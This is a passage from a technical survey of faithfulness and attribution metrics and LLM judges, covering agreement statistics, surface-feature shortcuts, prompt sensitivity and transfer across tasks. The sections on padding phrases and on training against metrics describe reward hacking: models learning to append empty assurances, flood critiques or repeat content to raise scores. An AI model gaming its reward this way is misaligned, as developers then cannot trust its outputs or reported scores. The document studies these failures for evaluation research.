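| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.915 | 0.775 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.913 | 0.779 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.907 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.954 | 0.880 |

The figures for GPT-5.4 imply a *p*ₑ of about 0.60, so chance could account for well over half of its agreement with the annotators.

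Four of the judges have similar figures and one is well ahead, but none of these figures measures reference-free agreement. The judge is given the question, a model's answer and a list of facts that annotators wrote from the PDF, but not the PDF itself. For each fact, it checks whether the answer states it next to a citation of the right page. An answer fails on any fact it leaves out but is not penalised for invented additions, so the test is closer to recall against a reference than to attributability. The paper prints the judge's prompt in full but shows only a picture of the annotators' labelling screen, so it is unclear whether the annotators worked from the same material as the judge.

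The annotators' alpha was 0.61, lower than any judge's kappa, but this doesn't show that the judges are better than people. Alpha compares individual annotators with each other, while kappa compares each judge with the annotators' combined verdict, which is less noisy. Feng, Zhou and colleagues also report a "majority agreement rate" of 0.918. If this is the share of individual labels that match the majority, a typical annotator matched it about as often as four of the judges did, and only Qwen3.6-Plus did clearly better. The annotators had a slight advantage, since their own votes counted towards the majority.

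Judges that have to read the source agree less well with people on LLM-AggreFact. The leaders reach a balanced accuracy of 79.5%, which would correspond to a kappa of about 0.59 if half the claims were supported, since kappa would then equal twice the balanced accuracy minus 1.

### Judges that see the source

The judges in Kochelka and colleagues' study did see the source, a set of one to nine short facts about Czech or Slovak topics. Four of the researchers rated 540 generated texts while they tuned the judges' prompt, and another 108 afterwards. The table gives *weighted kappa*, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so confusing 1 with 5 counts 16 times as much as confusing 4 with 5.

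| Judge | 540 texts used for tuning | 108 new texts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.56 | 0.35 |

The first four did well on the new texts, and the differences among them are too small to matter with only 108 ratings. The ratings also covered more than attributability, since a text lost marks if it omitted a fact or was in the wrong language. A text in the wrong language is easy to recognise without checking any facts, so part of the agreement may come from these easier cases, as with TaTA's U+A labels.

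A judge can agree well with people overall and still be biased in a particular comparison. To test whether models are less faithful to facts they have reason to disbelieve, Kochelka and colleagues made some of the inputs false. Kimi K3, acting as judge, scored texts about the real facts only 0.05 points higher than texts about the altered ones. But on the texts that people had also rated, its scores exceeded theirs by 0.35 points for real facts and 0.16 for altered ones. That 0.19-point difference in leniency is almost four times the 0.05-point effect, so the effect could come entirely from the judge. With DeepSeek as judge, the measured effect was more than three times as large.

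Agreement also depends on how strictly the judge and the annotator apply the rule. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three model judges matched one annotator on 90% to 95% of 101 claims. Another annotator accepted 12 claims that GPT-5.2 rejected, apparently because the model was stricter about overstatement. The two annotators agreed on 88% of the 49 claims they both labelled, so some of the disagreements with the models are over borderline claims that people would also dispute.

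Weaker judges have trouble even with single sentences. *Averaging Bias* (2026) argues that people's ratings of whole summaries don't reliably reflect the individual sentences. For that study, an annotator labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29%.

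### Judges and trained checkers on tables

In a study by Onderková and colleagues, crowd workers read 3,000 statements that four language models had written about Wikipedia tables, and highlighted any words that were incorrect, misleading, impossible to check or otherwise faulty. The team correlated these ratings with the scores of a Llama 3.3 70B judge and of TAPAS and TAPEX, two models trained to decide whether a table entails a statement.

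The Llama 3.3 judge had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.12 for TAPAS and 0.11 for TAPEX. TAPEX, which is pretrained to imitate the execution of database queries, did better on simple statements than on those that require counting or comparing. Llama 3.3 is far less capable than current models, so 0.53 doesn't show how well the best judges can do with tables.

The choice of metric affected the study's conclusion. In one of the two prompting set-ups, all six models tested had slightly lower TAPEX scores on new tables, which they could not have memorised, than on an old benchmark with a similar mix of topics. People found fewer errors on the new tables (444, compared with 539 on the old ones), where the models had written simpler, safer statements. Using TAPEX alone, one might have concluded that the models did worse on the new tables.

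Merimi and colleagues found a similar conflict between metrics on ToTTo when they compared BLEU with an NLI model's probability that the table cells entail the output. They studied LLaDA, a *diffusion language model*, which starts from masked text and fills in the words over several passes instead of writing from left to right.

| Version of LLaDA | BLEU | Entailment by the table |
|---|---|---|
| No examples in the prompt | 11.3 | 0.78 |
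| Five examples | 22.0 | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuned, one example | 24.2 | 0.36 |

The two metrics rank the versions in opposite orders. One of the paper's examples suggests why. The input gives a film, its year and a role, but the reference also names the actor. After seeing five examples of such references, LLaDA began to name an actor too, but it invented a false name. The sentence then has the same form as the reference, which raises its BLEU score, but the NLI model put the probability of a contradiction above 0.999.

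In a small manual check, entailment matched human judgements better than BLEU did. With three examples in the prompt, people judged 47% of the original model's outputs faithful and 27% of the fine-tuned model's. The original model also had the higher entailment score (0.62 against 0.53) but the lower BLEU score (21.8 against 23.3). With only 30 outputs per model, the gap between the human judgements could be chance. Entailment scores also seem too high for unfaithful text. People judged none of GPT-2's 30 outputs faithful, yet its average entailment score was 0.30.

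### Small changes to the prompt

A judge's verdict can depend on irrelevant details of the prompt. Kochelka and colleagues added one line saying whether the input facts were real, altered or fictional, which has no bearing on whether a text matches its input. With this line, 23.5% of DeepSeek's scores changed, and its weighted kappa with the human ratings fell from 0.59 to 0.50.

Some scores change even when the prompt stays the same, so the team also ran the original prompt twice. DeepSeek changed 11.1% of its scores between those runs, so the added line had a real effect. Kimi K3 changed 11.1% of its scores after the new line and 8.9% on a plain rerun, a difference too small to interpret. Prompt sensitivity therefore depends on the judge, and rerunning the same prompt is an easy way to measure it.

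The number of items a judge sees at once can also matter. In *DocScope*, the kappa of Qwen3.6-Plus fell from 0.88 to 0.83 when it judged several facts in one prompt. Feng, Zhou and colleagues suspect that the facts interfered with one another, but they used the combined prompt for their main results because it was cheaper.

Tuning the prompt on human ratings helps only if the improvement carries over to new texts. Kochelka and colleagues tuned their prompt using DeepSeek, which then did much worse on the 108 new texts than on the 540 old ones. Ratings of the old texts alone would have overstated DeepSeek's accuracy.

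### Repeatable but wrong

Stable scores across repeated runs don't show that a judge is accurate, though some users take them as a sign of quality. Tiwari tested this with two small judges that each scored 300 answers three times. Llama-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%. But Llama-3-8B had the lower correlation with people's ratings, and its scores were on average 23 points too high on a 100-point scale. The judges rated the general quality of answers, not support by a source, but the distinction between repeatability and accuracy applies to any judge, since a model that accepted every output would be perfectly repeatable.

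Agreement between judges is not much better as evidence. The two models' scores correlated at 0.53 with each other, well above either model's correlation with human ratings. The models may make the same mistakes, which averaging their scores would not remove.

Rerunning a judge is still useful for estimating how much of the difference between two systems is noise. If a tenth of the judge's scores change on a rerun, a small gap on a hundred outputs isn't good evidence that one system is better.

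### Judging one's own family

A judge might give undeservedly high scores to text from its own model or a closely related one, perhaps because the same claims tend to be plausible to both. Onderková and colleagues tested for this by correlating each judge's scores with human ratings, separately for each model's statements. The Llama judge's correlation was 0.56 on Llama's statements and between 0.46 and 0.61 on those of the other three models. They concluded that the judge was not biased towards Llama's statements.

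This test can't rule out the most obvious kind of favouritism, in which a judge adds the same bonus to every statement by its own model, because the bonus would not change the judge's correlation with people on those statements. A better check is to compare how the judge and the raters rank the models. Onderková and colleagues' tables allow this for their most varied set of topics. In both prompting set-ups, the Llama judge gave Llama the best score of the four models that people also rated. People found the fewest errors in Gemma's statements (109), then DeepSeek's (110), Llama's (128) and Qwen's (133). In one set-up, the judge ranked the three models other than Llama in the same order as people did.

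This is weak evidence of favouritism. People rated statements about 50 tables, while the judge's averages cover 200, and the difference between 109 and 128 errors could be due to chance. The DeepSeek model was built on Llama too, yet it didn't benefit in the same way. In *DocScope*, the Qwen3.6-Plus judge gave Claude Opus 4.7 a higher consistency rate (77%) than its own model (66%). The judge may still have favoured Qwen, but not by enough to put it first. The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a model family that isn't being compared, and to have people rate some outputs from every system.

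### Which test sentences are still hard

The five test sentences are invented, so they have no published scores, but the errors that judges make elsewhere indicate which ones they could still get wrong. They should get S1 right because it repeats a cell. The overlap metrics failed on S2 and S5 because these require arithmetic, but dividing 40 by 18 or turning 40% into "two in five" is easy for a current model.

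The greater risk with these two is that they are too strict. GauntletScore has a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. On LLM-AggreFact, the rule rejected 107 supported claims and caught only 29 unsupported ones. A rule like this could reject S5 because "two" and "five" are not in the table. In a sample of the system's errors on Wikipedia citations, Hobbs and Hinson also found that it often rejected fair paraphrases or failed to confirm a claim because a trivial detail was missing.

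A strong judge should easily catch the swapped percentages in S3 when the source has four cells and the output is one sentence. The same error is much harder to catch in a long summary. AggreFact-CNN pairs full news articles with summaries of several sentences, most of which are correct. One of the decision models, which read each summary whole, caught only 21 of the 57 unsupported ones, while GauntletScore caught 33. The errors that only GauntletScore found were mostly single wrong details, such as two sides swapped or a wrong quantity, and it found many of them only when it read the summary one sentence at a time. Splitting a long output can therefore help, even though splitting did little for the mostly one-sentence claims in the *MiniCheck* study. These estimates are rough because they rest on 57 failures. A direct test would be easy to build by swapping two numbers in summaries that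 people had accepted, much as *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) gradually alters answers to see whether scores fall.

Judges are most likely to disagree on S4, because its first half is correct and its second half is plausible. A lenient judge could accept it, especially if the prompt asks for an overall impression. The prompt should instruct the judge to fail a sentence if any part is unsupported, or to check "because of inheritance law" separately.

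## Features other than support that metrics respond to

A metric can agree with raters without detecting support. This will happen if unsupported outputs in the test data also differ from supported ones in other ways, such as length, fluency or how much they copy from the source, and the metric's scores follow those differences. The agreement will fail on data where these features no longer correlate with support.

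For example, a metric that passes copied outputs and fails reworded ones does well on test data where raters accept most copied outputs and reject most reworded ones. But it would fail every output from a new system that rewords everything, even the faithful ones.

It is hard to show that a metric responds to a surface feature itself rather than to support. In these data, even a perfect metric would give copied outputs higher scores, because more of them are supported. A correlation between a metric and a surface feature is therefore only a reason for suspicion. Better evidence comes from comparing outputs that share the feature, or from editing an output so that only the feature or only the support changes.

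### Copying, length and perplexity

Durmus and colleagues call a feature a *spurious correlate* if it correlates with human ratings in the data used to evaluate a metric, but not in a second set built to remove that correlation. In their example, a grammar checker would do very well on a test of dialogue replies that are all either professionally written or ungrammatical nonsense.

The *density* of a summary is the average length of the passages it copies from the article. On SummEval, the entailment metric DAE and the metric FactCC both correlated more strongly with density than with human ratings. DAE had a Spearman correlation of 0.76 with density and 0.38 with the ratings, and FactCC had 0.59 and 0.36. Density itself agreed with the ratings about as well as DAE did, and significantly better than FactCC.

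The gap between 0.38 and 0.76 is partly an artefact, since ratings contain noise and density doesn't. A partial correlation is more informative because it in effect compares summaries with the same density. If *M* is the metric, *H* the human rating and *D* the density,

partial correlation = (*r*(*M*,*H*) − *r*(*M*,*D*) × *r*(*D*,*H*)) / √[(1 − *r*(*M*,*D*)²)(1 − *r*(*D*,*H*)²)]

If density's correlation with the ratings is also 0.38, DAE's partial correlation is about 0.15, so DAE adds only a little to a measure of copying.

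For dialogue, the surface features were length and *perplexity*, which measures how unpredictable a language model finds a text. For a text of *N* words it is

perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*w*ᵢ | the words before *w*ᵢ)]

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Fluent, ordinary text has low perplexity. Neither feature depends on the conversation, yet a simple combination of the two agreed with human ratings better than every trained metric on one of three datasets. On another, the combination came close to the best trained metric, and on the third, perplexity alone did about as well as the best trained metric.

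Those ratings measured general quality. Durmus and colleagues also used ratings of whether a Wikipedia passage entailed a reply, which is much closer to attributability. Coverage and density both agreed with these ratings better than an entailment model trained for the purpose did. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.37 with the raters' judgements and 0.51 with density.

### Ranking strong summarisers, and a repair

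The metrics' reliance on copying matters most when the systems all copy little. Durmus and colleagues selected the SummEval systems with a faithfulness rating above 4.5 out of 5 and a density below 30. The table shows how often each metric ranked two systems in the same order as the raters did.

| Metric | All pairs of systems | Faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 56.5% | 26.6% |
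| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| FactCC's method on a newer model, Electra | 77.9% | 27.7% |
| The same, trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Neither FactCC nor DAE beats density in either column. Density no longer helps among the faithful systems, because their densities are nearly the same, and the trained metrics also fail on these systems.

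The last row is the repair. A network encodes the article and summary, and two predictors use the encoding, one to predict faithfulness and the other to predict density. The density predictor learns as usual, but training pushes the encoder in the opposite direction, so that it minimises

faithfulness loss − λ × density loss

with λ rising from 0 to 1. The encoder has to find features that predict faithfulness but make density hard to recover. The metric's correlation with density fell to 0.28, and its accuracy on the faithful systems was more than double that of the same model without the second predictor. Few systems are in that group, so the size of the gain is uncertain, and 59% is still close to guessing. The method also removes only the feature that somebody thought to name.

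### A classifier that sees only surface features

Ramprasad and Wallace examined newer metrics in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, first released in 2024. They trained a small neural network to predict human labels from six features: shared word pairs, shared names, similarity of meaning between sentences, the proportions of new words and new sentences, and how much shorter the summary is than its source. The training and test datasets did not overlap. The table gives AUCs for this classifier and six metrics. UniEval is a model trained to answer yes-or-no questions about a text's quality. The last column shows how well a similar network predicted each metric's scores from the same features.

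| Metric | Document summaries | Summaries that answer a query | Dialogue summaries | Spearman correlation of its scores with the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | 0.816 | 0.804 | 0.581 | 0.52 |
| SummaC | 0.813 | 0.840 | 0.531 | 0.66 |
| UniEval | 0.793 | 0.860 | 0.641 | 0.41 |
| MiniCheck | 0.864 | 0.900 | 0.742 | 0.56 |
| AlignScore | 0.869 | 0.913 | 0.744 | 0.55 |
| Prompted GPT-4 | 0.855 | 0.905 | 0.695 | 0.46 |
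| Surface features only | 0.764 | 0.841 | 0.640 | – |

The classifier matches or beats SummaC on two of the three kinds of summary, though the comparison somewhat favours the classifier because it was trained on human labels of summaries and SummaC was not. MiniCheck, AlignScore and GPT-4 are clearly better than the classifier on all three kinds, so they must respond to more than the features it uses. But MiniCheck's AUC of 0.90 is less impressive given that the classifier reaches 0.84 without checking facts.

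For the version published in 2025, Ramprasad and Wallace used the classifier to sort test examples into easy, medium and hard. An example is easy if surface features are enough to get the label right. Every metric did substantially worse on the hard examples.

Some of that drop would occur even for a perfect metric, because the hard group contains a larger share of mislabelled examples. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong, and surface features predict the true answer 80% of the time, independently of the labelling mistakes. Of the examples where the features disagree with the label, 31% are mislabelled, compared with 3% of the rest. A perfect metric would score 69% on the first group and 97% on the second. Having people relabel the hard examples would show how much of the drop is due to the metric's own errors.

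### Harmless edits and empty phrases

Ramprasad and Wallace next changed the summaries themselves. They took summaries that annotators had found inconsistent with their sources, each with a version in which a person had corrected the error and little else. The correction should raise the score. They also had a GPT-4 model rewrite the faulty summaries in ways that should not change the score, such as paraphrasing, simplifying, replacing words with synonyms or reordering sentences.

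Corrections raised the scores from MiniCheck, AlignScore and the GPT-4 judge most. Scores from SummaC and UniEval changed less, and those from QuestEval did not change on average. Some harmless edits affected scores as much as corrections did. All the metrics gave lower scores to sentences reworded with a negation, as when "mistakenly believed their ACT test was on a certain day" became "did not realize their ACT test was not on the day they thought". The team only spot-checked the rewriting model's work, so some of the edits may contain real errors.

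Adding an irrelevant sentence from the source to a summary containing an error raised most metrics' scores, often by as much as correcting the error did. Raters would still reject the summary because it contains the faulty sentence.

Empty phrases also raised the metrics' scores. The team looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the summaries each metric scored highest, and chose "the document discusses". They also tried a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document. Appending either one raised the scores of SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck by 0.1 to 0.15 on average. On 115 summaries whose authorship the team knew, the gain from using the phrases by themselves was three to eight times the gain from replacing small models with larger ones such as GPT-4, partly because the larger models hardly raised some of the scores.

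The hand-picked examples in the paper suggest a partial explanation:

| Metric | Faulty summary | Phrase alone | Both together | Average of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| SummaC | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

For MiniCheck and UniEval, the padded text's score is the average of the scores of its two parts. A high score for the added phrase is defensible, because a phrase without content can't contradict the source. The problem is the averaging. Using the lowest sentence score instead would fix it, because an extra sentence could then never raise the total. For AlignScore and SummaC, the padded text scores well above the average, so the phrase seems to affect these metrics in some other way as well.

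Padding hardly changed QuestEval's scores but lowered the GPT-4 judge's. Asked to explain its scores, the judge several times identified the added phrase as misleading. But it gave inflated scores when the whole summary was replaced by a disclaimer, "This summary reflects one possible understanding, though interpretations may differ." Adding a generic remark about complex topics lowered every metric's scores, so the effect of padding depends on its wording.

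### Answers with more and more errors

Besides resisting harmless edits, a metric needs to give a lower score when support is lost. *Can We Trust the Judges?*, from September 2026, tests this with answers to 100 questions that people had typed into Google. A program finds the names, quantities and other facts in a correct answer, and a language model ranks them by importance. The program then sorts most of them into four groups, and a language model replaces one group after another with plausible but wrong details.

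Each answer has five versions. A0 is a correct paraphrase. In the example about American independence, A1 moves the Declaration from 4 July to 5 August, A2 also changes the year to 1781, A3 turns the federal holiday into "an unofficial event", and A4 replaces British rule with Spanish. Scores should fall from A0 to A4, so a good method's scores have a correlation near −1 with the level of error.

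| Method | Pearson | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Six open-weight models as judges | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| RAGAS, using GPT-4o mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Claims split by a language model and checked by an NLI model (two versions) | −0.82 and −0.83 | −0.96 and −0.94 |

The RAGAS toolkit's correctness score splits the answer and the correct answer into claims and counts how many match. The study concludes that methods like this track errors better than judges do. If there are no ties, a tau of −0.95 means that 97.5% of the pairs of versions are in the right order, and −0.70 means 85%.

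But the design favours methods that count errors, because the level of error is roughly the number of facts changed, which is what RAGAS measures. A judge that applied the raters' rule perfectly, giving 1 to A0 and 0 to every version with an error, would have a Pearson correlation of −0.71 with the level and a tau of −0.63. The six judges' Pearson correlations are in the same range, so on their own they don't show that the judges missed anything. However, at least one judge often scored correct answers too low, and its scores for wrong answers stayed too high.

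The judges also compared each answer with a correct answer rather than with a source, and the experiments date from 2025, so the models are much weaker than those of late 2026. A similar test could be built in much the same way for sources and current judges.

### Minimal pairs

A *minimal pair* is two texts that differ only by a single error. S3 ("40% of women and 18% of men own a home") and its correct version ("18% of women and 40% of men own a home") form one. They have the same words, length and overlap with the table, so a metric that responds only to those features must give them equal scores, as PARENT-T does.

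The natural measure is the share of pairs in which the correct text scores higher. AUC, by contrast, compares outputs about different sources, so length or copying can raise a metric's AUC. BUMP is a set of 889 pairs that people wrote by adding one error to a news summary. *Can We Trust the Judges?* reports that the metrics that best separated good summaries from bad ones in BUMP were not always those that most often scored the correct summary in a pair higher.

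Even here, a language model could score the correct twin higher without using the table, because it may have learned that men own more property than women in many countries. Adding a second table with the two figures swapped addresses this, since it makes S3 correct and its twin wrong. A metric that ignores the table will score the same sentence higher both times, so it will get exactly one of the two comparisons right.

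Minimal pairs with one wrong detail miss some kinds of failure. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built narratives from true statements combined in misleading ways. Judges that read the whole text and methods that check one fact at a time were both vulnerable to these narratives.

### When a shortcut does no harm

Relying on a shortcut may do no harm while the data stay the same. If reworded summaries are less faithful in the texts a developer works with, a metric that penalises rewording will still find the bad ones. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dusek and Mahamood, 2025) reports that word overlap had a correlation of 0.63 with human judgements on short hotel descriptions written by language models, and often outperformed more complex methods developed on other kinds of text.

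A metric that responds to a feature other than support can still match human judgements as long as the feature predicts support as well as it did in the rated data. This is reasonable to assume when a developer compares systems similar to those the raters judged, on the same kind of source, or looks for the most likely failures of a system that hasn't changed. Even then, the feature can't distinguish between two systems that have it to the same degree, which is why density failed to separate the faithful summarisers.

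The assumption is much less safe once somebody uses the score to choose or shape the outputs. Suppose a system writes 16 candidates for each source and keeps the one with the highest score. If score and support are jointly normal with correlation *r* among candidates for the same source, then

average gain in support = *r* × average gain in score

with both in standard deviations. The best of 16 candidates scores about 1.77 above the average, so with an *r* of 0.3 its support is 0.53 above the average. The rest of the gain in score comes from features unrelated to support. This is still an improvement, because the candidates are ordinary outputs for which *r* holds.

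### Training a system to raise the score

Training on a metric changes what the system writes. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, each output gets a score, called the *reward*, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The outputs can become unlike any text in the rated data. For example, if ending every summary with an assurance that it agrees with the document raises the reward, the model can learn to do that, which is called *reward hacking*. The correlation with human ratings measured on the earlier data then no longer applies.

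Even a perfect faithfulness metric would be a poor reward by itself. A summary that copies the article's first sentence is fully attributable, so a model could get the highest reward without summarising anything. Developers therefore add rewards for content, which also have weaknesses.

Recent work on related rewards shows that models readily learn to exploit such weaknesses. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write human-like critiques. When the reward was recall of the human points, the model wrote far too many critiques, and its benchmark results fell as the reward rose. A reward that balanced precision and recall worked for longer, until the model began to repeat identical critiques. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes rewarding summaries of user information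 for making the user's behaviour easier to predict. The summaries came to consist largely of the user's activities and left out most of the other material.

Some teams penalise length because it is easy to exploit. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a summariser by hiding parts of a record, reconstructing them from the summary and having a judge score the reconstruction's precision and recall. Its reward is the judge's score minus λ times the summary's length as a share of the maximum, because the judge's score alone could favour summaries that keep nearly everything. In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025), two of the researchers read 200 summaries from their trained models and found no excessive repetition of the topic words that raised the reward. A length penalty may have helped prevent it. However, they were looking for one known exploit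 and could have missed a subtler one.

Rewarding consistency can also reduce contradictions. *MaxIM* (2026) presents a system that updates a summary as new text arrives. Removing its consistency reward raised contradictions on a set of chatbot conversations from 4.27% to 6.48%. The remaining reward, for informative summaries, had encouraged speculative claims. An imperfect consistency check can therefore be better than none, particularly when another part of the reward encourages the model to say more.

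Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, consider no single metric reliable enough to serve as a reward. They generate pairs of summaries with similar wording, score both with several metrics, and drop the pairs on which the metrics disagree strongly. They then train the model to prefer the better summary in each remaining pair. Similar wording makes length and copying less likely to decide the preference. Agreement among the metrics is a weaker safeguard, because adding the same empty phrase to a summary would tend to raise its score on all of SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck.

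## Whether agreement survives a change of task

Developers often use a metric on a kind of text it was not built for, because nobody has rated the new kind. If the metric's scores partly follow surface features such as copying, its agreement with raters may not carry over. Studies of tables, conversations and cited answers show results ranging from no loss of agreement to agreement no better than chance, but many change the raters and the statistics along with the task.

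### FactKB from news summaries to tables

FactKB normally scores a summary against a news article. In 2025, Haussmann instead gave it a table description and the table itself, written out as a line of text, and compared its scores with the raters' yes-or-no verdicts on TaTA's English texts. The Pearson correlation was 0.22, compared with the 0.43 to 0.47 that Feng and colleagues had reported for different versions of FactKB on the news summaries in FRANK.

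The real drop may be larger. The FRANK figures are partial correlations, whereas Haussmann appears to have used a plain correlation, which is usually higher when the texts come from both very weak and much stronger writers. A detector that only recognised incomprehensible sentences would reach 0.58 on TaTA as a whole, so FactKB probably misses many of these too. Under the normal model used earlier, 0.22 corresponds to an AUC of 0.63 to 0.66 if 50% to 80% of the texts are failures, compared with about 0.84 for each half of FRANK.

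Haussmann notes that FactKB beats chrF, the best of the older metrics, which had a correlation of 0.16. But he took that figure from Gehrmann and colleagues, who computed it over all eight languages and against the U+A label. The extra languages could affect the comparison, though the different label may not, since Haussmann describes a text as attributable only if it is also understandable. TaTA has roughly 760 rated English texts, and even if Haussmann used them all, the 95% interval around FactKB's correlation of 0.22 runs from about 0.15 to 0.29, which includes chrF's 0.16. Computing chrF on the same English texts would show whether FactKB is better.

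The need for arithmetic is probably the most important difference between the news and table tasks. Most of the TaTA sentences that raters accepted compare or combine several cells, as S2 does. FactKB's extra training covered entities and their relations, which helps little with numbers. Haussmann's own models often wrote phrases such as "increased from 15 percent to 15 percent". To reject such a phrase, a metric has to detect that nothing increased, even if both numbers are in the table.

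The format of the input may also matter. FactKB learned from strings of short facts in its first stage of training, but all the human labels in its second stage came with articles in ordinary prose. A large table may also exceed FactKB's limit of 512 word pieces. A model can still get the necessary information from this format, because Haussmann's version of STATA reached 0.59 with the same kind of input. That model was about ten times as large as FactKB and had learned from TaTA ratings.

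Short outputs are a less likely cause, because the XSum summaries in FactKB's training data are also single sentences. If FactKB had learned that single-sentence summaries are usually unfaithful, it would give all of TaTA's sentences low scores, but lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change a correlation.

These explanations would be easy to test. Rewriting the tables as prose would isolate the effect of the format, and scoring sentences about a single cell separately from sentences that compare cells would isolate the effect of the arithmetic. Haussmann did neither, so the relative sizes of the effects are unknown.

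### Four tasks on one scale

*TRUE* made comparisons across tasks easier by converting 11 English datasets to the same yes-or-no label, which records whether the whole text is consistent with its source. Five datasets contain summaries, and three contain dialogue. Two others, FEVER and VitaminC, pair claims with evidence from Wikipedia, and the last, PAWS, contains paraphrases. None of the datasets uses tables as sources.

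Under the strict conversion, a SummEval summary counts as consistent only if all three experts gave it 5 out of 5, and a claim that the evidence neither supports nor refutes counts as inconsistent. PAWS fits less well, because a sentence that repeats only half of its source is attributable but isn't a paraphrase. But its false paraphrases are useful because most contain the kind of error in S3. In one example, the source has Tommy Lee as producer and Michael Beinhorn on drums, and the false paraphrase swaps their roles.

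The table gives AUCs averaged over the datasets for each task. Q² is a question-based metric developed for dialogue.

| Metric | Summaries | Dialogue | Fact verification | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model trained on ANLI | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| SummaC | 0.80 | 0.81 | – | 0.88 |
| Q² | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| FactCC | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| BERTScore against the source | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
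| QuestEval | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Word overlap with the source | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

SummaC has no figure for fact verification because its NLI model learned from VitaminC, which includes FEVER examples.

*TRUE* concludes that one metric can do well on every task, because the first three in the table all average above 0.80 on datasets they were not trained on. Their order still depends on the task. The NLI model leads on summaries, and Q² leads on dialogue, the task it was made for. FactCC, which was trained on altered news sentences, scores 10 points lower on dialogue than on summaries, while most of the others score higher. The metrics also differ in size as well as method. The NLI model and Q² use language models with 11 billion parameters, and FactCC uses a much smaller one. A smaller version of the NLI model scored 4.7 points lower on average.

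Averaging the first three metrics' scores for each text gave a mean AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.82 for the best single metric. When one of the three failed and the average succeeded, the other two had usually been right. Combining different kinds of metric is therefore a reasonable precaution on a new task, provided they don't share a weakness.

Word overlap does surprisingly well on dialogue, mainly because of one dataset, BEGIN, where its AUC is 0.86, compared with 0.83 for the NLI model. Supported and unsupported replies in BEGIN differ more than usual in how many words they share with the source. On PAWS, where supported and unsupported sentences both share most of their words with the source, overlap is no better than guessing.

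Dialogue also contains statements that no source could support. One reply begins "I've never heard of stamps" and then correctly defines philately. Some metrics marked such replies as inconsistent because of the personal remark. *TRUE* examined by hand 62 dialogue replies that metrics had misjudged, and attributed 10 of the errors to this problem. A metric for dialogue needs a rule for such remarks, which summaries rarely contain.

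Some of the metrics' apparent failures were errors in the human labels. When the team checked the labels, it found errors in 10 of 100 random examples and in 35 of 80 examples that all three leading metrics had misclassified. A metric's AUC on a new dataset therefore depends partly on how carefully people labelled the data.

### The SEAHORSE metric on other tasks

The *SEAHORSE* team ran its attribution metric on the *TRUE* datasets without further training. It compared the metric with an English NLI model of similar size that had learned from FEVER, VitaminC and PAWS, among others. These are the AUCs:

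| | Summaries | Dialogue | FEVER | VitaminC | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SEAHORSE* metric | 0.83–0.94 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| NLI model | 0.76–0.90 | 0.83–0.92 | 0.95 (trained on it) | 0.98 (trained on it) | 0.99 (trained on it) |

The *SEAHORSE* metric performs best on all five sets of summaries, but three of the sets contain XSum summaries, and some of the metric's training articles also came from XSum.

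Dialogue is a better test of transfer, and the metric performs well on it. The NLI model leads by only 0.01 on two of the three dialogue sets and by 0.05 on the third, DialFact. The NLI model's training may also have helped it on DialFact, because people judged conversational claims against Wikipedia evidence, much as in FEVER.

The metric's AUC was 0.85 on its own test set, no lower on dialogue, and higher on summaries from other datasets. This is more likely to reflect differences in the ratings than better performance, because less noisy labels raise the AUC of an unchanged metric. Most *SEAHORSE* summaries have one rating each, and raters often disagreed, while several of the summary sets in *TRUE* use the majority verdict of three people.

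The metric scores lowest on VitaminC, at 0.78. VitaminC contains pairs of slightly different versions of a Wikipedia sentence, along with claims that one version supports and the other refutes. Length and topic give little help in telling the two versions apart, so this score may be closer to what the metric can do when it has to rely on the facts.

### Citations with full, partial and no support

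When search engines write answers, their citations often support only part of a sentence. Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text*, tested metrics on 12,681 pairs of a statement and a cited web page. People had judged that 52% of the citations gave full support, 11% partial and 36% none. In one case of partial support, the page confirmed that Macquarie Island is the most humid place in Australia but did not confirm the island's location.

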